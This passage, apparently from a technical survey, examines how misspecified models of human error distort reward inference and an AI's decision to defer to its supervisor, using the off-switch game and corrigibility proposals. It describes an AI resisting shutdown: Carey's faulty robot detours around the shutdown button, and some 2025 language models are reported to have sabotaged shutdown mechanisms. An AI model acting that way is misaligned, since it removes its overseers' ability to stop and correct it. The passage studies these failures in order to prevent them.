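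The experiments were more reassuring than the bounds. In three 8-by-4 grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner inferred the goal's value on the assumption that she was noisily optimal, but she either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the error in the inferred value was small when the divergence between the assumed and actual human models was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

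Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others had not finished learning to play.

For the test with human data, 10 people played a simplified version, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to neglect gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers changed the learner's model of the player step by step from a near-optimal player to this imitation, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model improved.

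These tests support the view that better human models lead to better inferences, but the task was easy because the learner had to find only a single number, which ruled out errors that mix up rewards now with rewards later. The human test also moved the model straight toward the truth, and included no other models that were equally close to the truth.

### Which errors standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the difference between two reward functions with a distance called STARC, which is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The distance limits how much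 a person could lose, as a share of her largest possible loss, if an AI pursued the inferred reward instead of the true one.

Here, a model tolerates a deviation if the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within a chosen distance of the true reward, whatever the true reward is. The same guarantee must hold when the model is correct, and the person's behavior must always be possible under the model.

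The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models provably tolerate a deviation exactly when the person acts as the model would predict for someone with slightly different values. A person who is slightly mistaken about her goal fits this description.

| Wrong assumption about the person | Guaranteed distance between inferred and true reward |
|---|---|
| Noise scale | 0, however large the error |
| Discount factor | None below 0.5, however small the error |
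| Probabilities of outcomes | None below 0.5, however small the error |
| Any small change in her policy | None below 1 |

The first row covers the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. A wrong noise scale multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The error can still affect whether an assistant should defer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact about scaling to bound how far a demonstrator with a different noise level falls short of the behavior the learner expects. The bound grows with the square of the mismatch, so assuming a noise scale 50 percent too high gives a bound 25 times as large as assuming one 10 percent too high.

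The next two rows apply to perfect optimality too. For the discount factor, the only condition on the environment is that the person's actions affect what happens next. The last row covers every model in which her policy changes continuously with her rewards. Even when a model of perfect optimality is correct, it does not identify the ranking of policies except in the simplest environments, because different rankings can have the same best policy.

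### Why a small error can reverse a ranking

The upgrade example shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9, the upgrade is worth 9.05 and the bill is worth −10. Accepting is worth 9.05 − 9 = 0.05, so she accepts 51 percent of the time. A learner that knows how much she dislikes the bill but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 will infer that the upgrade is worth 8.95. If an assistant uses this figure with the correct discount factor, it will value accepting at 8.95 − 9 = −0.05 and refuse.

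An assistant that kept using the wrong discount factor for the same offer would calculate 8.95 − 8.9 = 0.05 and accept, because the two errors would cancel. The inferred values become dangerous when the assistant applies them in a new setting or with a corrected model of how the person discounts.

A person's false beliefs about outcomes can do more damage. Skalse and Abate describe a person moving across a grid where the floor is either firm or slippery. On a slippery floor, a step to the right is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, and another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both average 1 per step on the slippery floor. Both also reverse the signs for moves to the left, so someone who believes the floor is slippery will head right under either function. If the floor is actually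 firm, every step right goes straight, and under the second function she would do better heading left. A robot that assumes she knows the floor is firm will conclude that she likes going right, even if the second function is hers.

The result about small changes in her policy has a simpler cause, which is that people with opposite preferences can have almost identical policies. A person who values accepting an offer at 0.01 accepts it 50.25 percent of the time, and one who values it at −0.01 accepts it 49.75 percent of the time. Excluding reward functions with only small numbers does not help, because large rewards can nearly cancel. If the bill is worth −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, an upgrade worth 9.01 produces the first policy and one worth 8.99 produces the second.

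### Why the two results do not conflict

The pessimistic and optimistic results are both correct because they use different measures of error. In the example with the wrong discount factor, the learner's estimate of the upgrade's value is off by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01, which is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure. But the inferred reward ranks accepting and refusing in the wrong order, so if this is Alice's only decision, the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible. The table shows that the measures can also disagree in the other direction.

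| True value of accepting | Inferred value | Squared error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 81 | 0 |

Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, and they bound the average error over the data a person is likely to produce, while Skalse and Abate allow every reward function that fits, so one bad case rules out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique reward and for not establishing when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their own results might be less severe if designers could rule out some reward functions in advance. For instance, an assistant might know that nobody enjoys paying a bill.

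When Alice's values are close to zero, squared error is a better guide than the ranking to how much she loses from a single decision. If the assistant refuses an upgrade worth 0.05 to her, she loses only 0.05, even though the ranking is completely wrong. But the loss grows with the size of the rewards that offset each other. If the bill were worth −1,000, the same error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the inferred value of the upgrade by 10. Skalse and Abate's warning therefore matters most for decisions that trade a large benefit now against a large loss later.

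Skalse and Abate's 2022 theorems concern what a model of human behavior can guarantee, not how often it fails. They therefore do not show that a slightly wrong model usually fails, although *Supervised Reward Inference* summarizes the paper as proving that a wrong model almost always produces an incorrect reward function. In a longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of people will be free of error, so a designer needs to know which errors are tolerable.

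### Biases that help and biases that mislead

An irrational person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the robot models her irrationality correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. They measured how much probability a robot finally assigned to the person's true reward function. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses could, at the right strength, make the person more informative than a perfectly rational one.

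The clearest numbers come from a simulated driver who wants to merge into a lane between two other cars. The driver has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much she cares about speed, and plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the robot gives to the true reward function. The third column converts this loss back into a probability.

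| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability | Similarity of inferred and true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 |

The robot learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, because its log loss was close to 1.386, the score for guessing at random among the four reward functions. She merged between the cars however much she cared about speed. The more short-sighted drivers also merged if speed mattered little to them, but they left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot, which revealed their preference. The last column comes from a second inference method, which the researchers started at the true weights to help it converge, so those figures probably overstate the method's accuracy.

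This advantage depends on the robot knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume Boltzmann noise instead, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior and kept its initial beliefs. Assuming the wrong model worsened the inferences by much more than they varied from one bias to another.

A robot can infer the wrong values if it mistakes short-sightedness for random error. Suppose a nearby prize is worth 1 to a person, and the robot thinks a distant prize is equally likely to be worth 4 or 1 to her. She is too short-sighted to consider the distant prize, so she always takes the nearby one. If the robot assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1, it expects her to take the nearby prize 5 percent of the time if the distant one is worth 4, and 50 percent of the time if it is worth 1. After seeing her take the nearby prize twice, it puts the probability that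 the distant prize is worth 4 at only 0.9 percent. A robot that knew she was short-sighted would correctly leave that probability at 50 percent.

A model of human error can be useful without being exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a robot that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a robot that modeled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person was actually planning only a few steps ahead. These results agree with those of Hong and colleagues' experiments. But both sets of experiments considered a limited set of possible rewards, which leaves out most of the extreme cases behind Skalse and Abate's theorems.

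### Limited attention and missing information

More recent work examines errors that remain whatever amount of noise the model assumes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates 100 trips by a driver who pays too much attention to some kinds of object and too little to others. The researchers fitted a standard model, which assumes full attention, to these trips by adjusting the rewards, the noise scale, the rate of random actions and the discount factor. No combination captured the driver's behavior adequately.

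A designer can at least tell from a poor fit that something is wrong. A more flexible reward function might have fitted the trips better by treating her lapses of attention as preferences, as happens when an analyst sets each reward to the logarithm of a choice probability.

The error can also lie in the record of what the person knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider data from settings such as hospitals, where a doctor may have acted on something that nobody wrote down. A sensible treatment then looks like a mistake, or like evidence of strange priorities. This resembles the error of a robot that is wrong about a person's options, but here the robot is wrong about what the person knew.

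Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions appear optimal. If the change is small and medically plausible, missing information is a reasonable explanation. But the method cannot confirm this explanation, because a doctor who had all the facts and made a mistake could leave the same record.

People's choices also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for modeling human errors, including those that estimate a person's biases from data, assume that her policy stays fixed. If Alice refused upgrades last year because she had never tried one, a model that treats all her choices alike will count those refusals as evidence that she dislikes upgrades.

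## How a wrong noise model changes the decision to defer

An AI with a wrong noise model for a person can make two errors when deciding whether to defer to her. It can mispredict how she will answer a proposal. It can also misjudge what the proposed action is worth to her, because it has usually inferred that from her past choices using the same model. The two errors can reinforce each other.

### Wrong predictions and wrong beliefs

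Let π̂ be the approval curve the AI assumes and π the true one. The values of acting and of shutting down do not depend on either curve. If the AI's belief about U is sound, the error in Δ therefore comes entirely from the value of asking:

calculated Δ − true Δ = E[U(π̂(U) − π(U))]

The formula weights each wrong prediction by what is at stake. If bookings worth 1 and bookings worth 10 are equally common, misjudging Alice's approval rate by 10 percentage points on those worth 1 does as much harm as misjudging it by 1 percentage point on those worth 10.

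If the belief is also wrong, the AI averages over the wrong values of U. Suppose a booking is worth either 10 or −10 to Alice, and the assistant starts out 90 percent sure that it is worth 10. She refused the same booking last month. Her answers follow the logit curve with β = 5, so she is right 88 percent of the time. The assistant assumes β = 20, which would make her right only 62 percent of the time.

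| β used to interpret her past refusal | β used to predict her next answer | Probability that the booking is good | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 5 (correct) | 55% | 3.3 |
| 5 (correct) | 20 | 55% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 5 (correct) | 85% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 85% | −2.2 |

Neither error alone would stop the assistant from asking, but together they make Δ negative. The assistant treats her earlier refusal as a likely slip and expects her to slip again, so it books the hotel. This leaves her 3.3 worse off on average than if it had asked.

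### The right belief about the wrong supervisor

The next table keeps the belief correct and varies only the supervisor. It uses the second hotel example, in which the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40, and Δ would be 0.5 with a perfect judge.

| How she really errs | What the assistant assumes | Calculated Δ | True Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 2% of bad bookings, refuses no good ones | Errs 2% of the time in both directions | −0.32 | 0.49 | Books without asking, loses 0.49 |
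| Logit, β = 5 | Errs 6.3% of the time at any stakes | −2.08 | 0.18 | Books without asking, loses 0.18 |
| Logit, β = 5 | Logit, β = 10 | −0.49 | 0.18 | Books without asking, loses 0.18 |
| Logit, β = 5 | Never errs | 0.50 | 0.18 | Asks, loses nothing |
| Logit, β = 10 | Logit, β = 5 | 0.18 | −0.49 | Asks, loses 0.49 |
| Errs 5% of the time at any stakes | Never errs | 0.50 | −1.55 | Asks, loses 1.55 |

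A designer could easily make the mistake in the first row. If an audit of past bookings found that Alice let 2 percent of the bad ones through, the designer might enter 2 percent as her error rate. But she never refuses a good booking, so asking her cannot be worse than acting. The assistant wrongly expects her to refuse 2 percent of good bookings and so lose 2 percent of the expected gain of 40.5, which accounts for the whole error of 0.81.

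In the second row, the assistant has her average error rate exactly right but still gets the wrong sign. It assumes she is equally likely to make a mistake on every booking, when her mistakes are concentrated on bookings that matter little.

If the assistant's belief about U is correct, wrongly skipping the question loses at most 0.5, the benefit of asking a perfect judge, but wrongly asking can lose far more, for example 20 if the supervisor answers at random. So if only the assistant's predictions of the supervisor's answers could be wrong, a cautious designer would make a confident assistant lean toward acting.

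The argument for leaning toward deference depends on errors in the assistant's belief. Suppose the booking is really worth between −40 and 60, as in the first hotel example, but the assistant has wrongly inferred a range of −10 to 90. With the supervisor from the first row, the true Δ is 0.98 × 8 = 7.84. The assistant still calculates −0.32 and books without asking, but the loss from this mistake is now 16 times as large.

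### When a wrong noise scale does no harm

An AI can be badly wrong about the noise scale and still make the right decision if it makes the same error throughout. This can happen when it learns Alice's values only from choices that follow Luce's rule, with shutdown among the options, and assumes a noise scale k times the true one.

1. Her choices reveal only U/β, so every value the AI infers is k times the true value.
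2. The approval curve also depends only on U/β. The AI divides an inflated value by an equally inflated β and predicts her answers correctly.
3. The values of asking, acting and shutting down are therefore all multiplied by k (shutting down stays at zero), which gives

calculated Δ = k × true Δ

Since k is positive, Δ keeps its sign. In the hotel example with β = 5, an assistant that assumed β = 10 would infer a range of −20 to 180 and calculate a Δ of 0.37, twice the true value of 0.185. In the third row of the table above, the same wrong β turned Δ negative because the assistant already knew the range in absolute terms. The result also holds for Gaussian noise, but not if the assistant assumes the wrong kind of noise, for example by treating oversights as logit errors.

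This result can fail when the AI has a **prior** about the size of U, a belief that does not come from her choices, because it cannot rescale that belief to match its wrong β. In the example of last month's refusal, the assistant could not rescale U because it knew in advance that the booking was worth 10 or −10. The result therefore holds only if the prior favors no scale over any other.

A cost of asking also breaks it if the AI knows the cost in absolute terms, such as minutes of Alice's time. Suppose asking costs 0.1 and the true β is 5. An assistant that assumes β = 2 will infer values only 40 percent as large as the true ones. It will calculate that asking has a benefit of 0.07 and will not ask, although the real benefit is 0.18. This assistant asks too little because it thinks Alice is more reliable than she is, whereas one that overestimated her noise would ask too often.

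In practice, the noise model is most likely to fail because Alice is not equally noisy when she makes her own choices and when she answers proposals. If she made her past choices carefully at her desk, with β = 5, but answers proposals less carefully on her phone, with β = 10, the assistant will calculate a Δ of 0.18 when the true value is −0.49, and it will defer when it shouldn't. If she made her past choices in a hurry but answers proposals carefully, with the two β values swapped, the assistant will calculate −0.49 when the true value is 0.18, and it will stop asking her when it should defer.

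### Robots that take orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a closely related result about a wrong β. In its model, a human gives a robot an order in each round. The robot updates its estimate of what she values, then either obeys or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's price and location. The human knows the weights and chooses her orders by Luce's rule, while the robot has to learn the weights from her orders.

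If the robot's model is correct and it acts on the average of its updated belief, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It does strictly better unless the human is perfectly rational, because it can sometimes recognize a bad order. With a noisier human, this advantage is larger in the long run but takes longer to appear, because her orders are less informative.

Theorem 5 of Milli and colleagues compares two ways of estimating the weights when the robot is wrong about β. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the person's past orders most probable. Those orders depend only on the weights divided by β, so a wrong β multiplies every estimated weight by the same number, which doesn't change the best action. A wrong β can change the action chosen by a robot that starts from a prior and averages over its updated belief. Such a robot relies too much on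 its prior if it assumes too much noise, and too much on the person's orders if it assumes too little.

The same cancellation explains both this theorem and the rescaling of Δ, but the theorem covers only what the robot does after it hears an order, not whether it should ask. Maximum likelihood protects the robot from a wrong β by keeping only a single best estimate, which discards the uncertainty that makes asking worthwhile. This is a serious drawback in the off-switch game, where such a robot never defers to anyone who might err.

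Maximum-likelihood estimation makes a robot more obedient at the start of Milli and colleagues' game. The robot follows the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one, so it obeys any first order that another robot acting on estimated weights would obey. (It has to cap the size of the weights, because after a single order larger weights always fit better.) A robot with a prior may refuse a reasonable first order that conflicts with its prior.

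### Reasons the robot cannot represent

Getting β wrong is a mild error compared with leaving out something the person cares about. Suppose Alice is choosing among three hotels that score 1, 2 and 3 for comfort and the same for location. She orders her robot to book the middle one because only that hotel takes dogs. If the robot considers only comfort and location, no weights make the middle hotel the single best choice. The robot will never follow this order, however often she repeats it, because in its model the order can only be a mistake.

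Milli and colleagues simulated robots with missing or extra features, using ten possible actions, β = 2 and randomly drawn weights. A maximum-likelihood robot that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct list. It still outperformed the robot that always obeyed, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum possible, because it could learn to give the irrelevant features no weight.

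The paper concludes that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few. But the simulated human followed Luce's rule exactly, so these results do not show how the robot would cope with someone who overlooks options or reacts to decoys.

They also propose a trial period in which the robot can discover that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if it had seen only that order. A maximum-likelihood robot with an adequate model should nearly always choose the action it was ordered to take, because it follows any first order that some weights could justify. If its choices often differ from the orders, it concludes that its model is inadequate and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the trial period when features were missing, and equally well when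 none were.

The trial does little harm, since the robot only has to follow a few orders that it might have improved on. But it detects only errors that show up as bad predictions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software records two different actions as one. The human always chooses the better action, and because the robot cannot tell the two apart, it appears to predict her perfectly. When the trial ends, it performs the worse one every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot passes the trial and then ignores every shutdown order.

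### How learning ends deference

Even an AI with a correct model defers less as it learns. Milli and colleagues prove that their robot becomes less obedient until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. AI safety researchers call this fully updated deference. Deferring less is harmless if the AI has learned the right values, but an AI with a wrong model also defers less as it learns.

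Agrawal and colleagues derived a condition for normal beliefs and logit errors that shows why. The AI defers only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its belief about U. As it collects data, σ² shrinks toward zero and μ settles on some value. Unless that value is exactly zero, the AI eventually stops deferring, whether or not the value is correct.

This can happen after only two answers. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Alice, and β = 5. Each time she clicks "proceed", the odds that the action is good rise by a factor of about 7.4, and each refusal lowers them by the same factor. After two clicks, the assistant gives the action a 98 percent chance of being good. One refusal would lower that to 88 percent, and the assistant would still act, so Δ is −1.0. The assistant gives a new answer no more weight than an old one, so it stops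 deferring as soon as a single refusal could not change its decision.

If Alice could have refused, the assistant is right to stop asking. But suppose, as in an earlier example, that her screen showed only "proceed now" and "proceed later". Her clicks then give no evidence of whether she wants the action, and asking with a real "stop" button would be worth 3.8 more than acting or shutting down. Yet after ten clicks, the assistant puts the odds that the action is good at almost 500 million to one. It would take ten refusals to bring the assistant back to even odds, but it no longer gives her the chance to refuse.

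More data of the same kind makes the problem worse, but a model that allows for the error helps. For example, the assistant might give a 10 percent probability to the hypothesis that Alice had no way to refuse.

| Clicks on "proceed" in a row | Δ if the assistant is sure she could refuse | Δ if it allows a 10% chance that she could not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | −1.2 | 1.0 |

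With the richer model, the assistant keeps asking, and it has a stronger reason to ask after ten clicks than after one. Alice has a 28 percent chance of clicking "proceed" ten times in a row if she likes the action and can refuse it, but she is certain to do so if she cannot refuse. The assistant therefore raises the probability that her clicks were uninformative from 10 to 44 percent.

The drawback is that the AI asks some unnecessary questions. If she could refuse all along and the action really is worth 10, each question loses 1.2 on average, although her first refusal would show that she can refuse. The designer also has to think of the right hypothesis in advance. Adding every conceivable hypothesis doesn't solve this, because a completely unrestricted model of her errors fits any values.

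A cruder remedy is to keep the AI more uncertain about U than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### A human who acts in order to inform

The human's behavior can also fail to correct an AI that misunderstands what the behavior is for. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The shape needs either both remaining blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

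Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 70 percent sure she wants the second. The robot assumes she acts as if she were working alone. If she places her block at the side, the robot expects that move with certainty if she wants the first shape and with a 50 percent chance if she wants the second, so its probability for the first shape rises only from 30 to 46 percent. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she places her block on top, the robot puts its own at the side and again completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she cannot stop it from building that shape, however rational it assumes her to be.

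A robot that expects her to choose her move partly to inform it avoids this problem. It interprets a block at the side as a request for the first shape and a block on top as a request for the second. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in the limit where she is perfectly rational, this robot becomes certain of her goal in one step from any starting belief.

This fix relies on another assumption about her behavior. If she actually acts as if she were working alone, a block on top always means the second shape, but a block at the side could mean either, and the robot will sometimes misread it. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this concern. They reply that such a robot is at least more responsive to what the person does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. This is true in the example, where each of her two moves now leads to a different shape.

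### An error that no order can correct

Carey shows that an AI may ignore a human even when it considers her almost infallible. In his game, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The robot assumes that she gives the best order at least 99 percent of the time. But it does not consider the 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make it mistake the loss of 50 for a gain of 54.

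A faulty robot believes that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. Both values beat the safe option, so the robot takes the risky option whatever she orders. In 5 percent of games, the robot is faulty and the risky option is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. In the other games, she can get at most 2 when the risky option is good (half of all games) and 1 when it is bad and the robot works (45 percent). Her average is therefore at most 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05, so she loses on average under every policy.

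Adding a shutdown button partway along the risky path changes nothing if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty robot's only error is its belief about U, but under that belief the expected loss l from continuing is zero. The break-even error rate is therefore also zero, so the robot won't defer even to a human who is 99 percent reliable.

The result changes if programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe option and press the button if the robot takes the risky one anyway. She gets 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

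The override works only while the robot cannot avoid it. Carey considers a version in which a path leads around the point where the button works. A faulty robot takes that path, because it expects the human to press the button at least occasionally, and the game becomes a losing one again. He then tries to remove the robot's reason for avoiding the button:

- A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut itself down, so the human gets nothing.
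- *Utility indifference* pays the robot, when it shuts down, whatever it expected to earn by continuing. If the detour costs slightly more than the direct path, the robot stays on the direct path and the override works. If the detour brings a slight benefit, for example because the robot can reuse parts of the shutdown mechanism, it takes the detour and the human loses.

Carey's probabilities are illustrative, and the game shows only that such failures are possible. His practical recommendation is to make the shutdown mechanism a small module whose code programmers can verify, so that it works even when the AI's prior, reward function and model of the human are faulty. The AI must also have no reason to remove the module.

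An instruction to allow shutdown is not such a module. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who told language models that they would be shut down partway through a series of tasks. Several leading 2025 models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions.

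### What obedience needs from the human

An AI that always obeys is only as good as its orders. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, state three conditions that together guarantee the human an expected utility of at least zero:

- **Obedience.** The AI, including any programs it has created, shuts down whenever she asks.
- **Vigilance.** She asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing would be worse for her than stopping. She may also ask when she does not need to.
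- **Caution.** Shutting down never leaves her with a negative expected utility. Without this condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Vigilance is the assumption that noise can lead a supervisor to wrong refusals but never to wrong approvals. This is the opposite of the supervisor whose only error is missing bad actions. The AI also has to avoid undermining the supervisor's vigilance, for instance by withholding information. Carey and Everitt compare four methods by how far they ensure these conditions.

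| Method | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Expects the same reward whether or not she stops it | May create programs that do not shut down |
| Causal indifference | Prepares for both instructions as if it could not influence which one she gives | Has no incentive to keep her well informed |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Learns her values from her behavior and maximizes them, as in the off-switch game | May ignore her if she seems irrational or if its prior is wrong |
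| Constrained optimization | Pursues its task only in ways that satisfy all three conditions | Needs her true utility function to check vigilance and caution |

Only the last method, Carey and Everitt's own, guarantees all three conditions without strong further assumptions. They admit that it is not a full solution, because a designer who had the true utility function could just tell the AI to maximize it. They suggest approximations that need less knowledge of her values. For example, other AIs could debate a plan's merits in front of her to keep her vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible side effects could keep the AI cautious.

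### Putting deference in the objective

Several recent proposals make the AI value deference directly, so that it no longer has to calculate Δ. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate goals. In order of priority, they are to wait for the human's decision, to keep the off switch working, to tell the truth, to avoid irreversible effects, and to do its task. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅. To make deference win every conflict, the weights must satisfy

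α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

where B is the largest size the task reward can have. The AI scores +1 on the first goal if it waits and −1 if it acts or shuts itself down, so failing to wait costs it 2α₁. The most it could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task by not waiting is twice the right-hand side, which is always less.

This condition includes neither the belief about U nor the approval curve. Nayebi points out that the AI therefore waits however irrational the human is, and whatever each side knows. This avoids Garber and colleagues' odd result that a better-informed human can make an AI defer less. The approach would also still work despite Carey's sign error, as long as the error affected only the task reward and that reward stayed within its limit, but it would fail if the sign error were in the first goal.

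In practice, an AI would have to learn these goals from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is then at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the learning error. But the learning error is the largest error over all possible situations, so a system that is accurate on average could still have no useful guarantee.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* goes further and gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no gain on the task can outweigh it and the task reward needs no limit. The paper also makes the value of shutting down depend on what the person has just said, since she wants the AI to stop only when she tells it to. It warns that an AI would find this simple rule hard to learn from preference data, so designers would probably have to build it in.

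Another design does not require the AI to be uncertain about the person's values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an AI with incomplete preferences. The AI could prefer one outcome to another if it runs for the same length of time in both, but it would have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so it would have no reason to resist or seek shutdown.

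All these designs keep the human able to stop the AI even when its model of her is wrong, but they don't improve her answers. Nayebi proves that an AI can satisfy the usual criteria for accepting correction and still leave the human worse off on average. His guarantee that she benefits assumes she is vigilant, yet an autonomous car built to his specification would wait for the toddler's decision even though a toddler doesn't meet that assumption.

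The size of this loss depends on how she errs. In the second hotel example, an assistant that always waits for a supervisor who is wrong 2 percent of the time gives up 0.32 per booking, less than 1 percent of the booking's value. The loss can be much greater for the assistant that deletes old files. In the earlier case, where each harmful deletion means a loss of 500 and the user misses half of the harmful deletions, always asking is worth 9 − 25 = −16, compared with zero for leaving the files alone. An AI that always waits for her decision would keep proposing deletions unless its designer had foreseen how often she would miss the harm.
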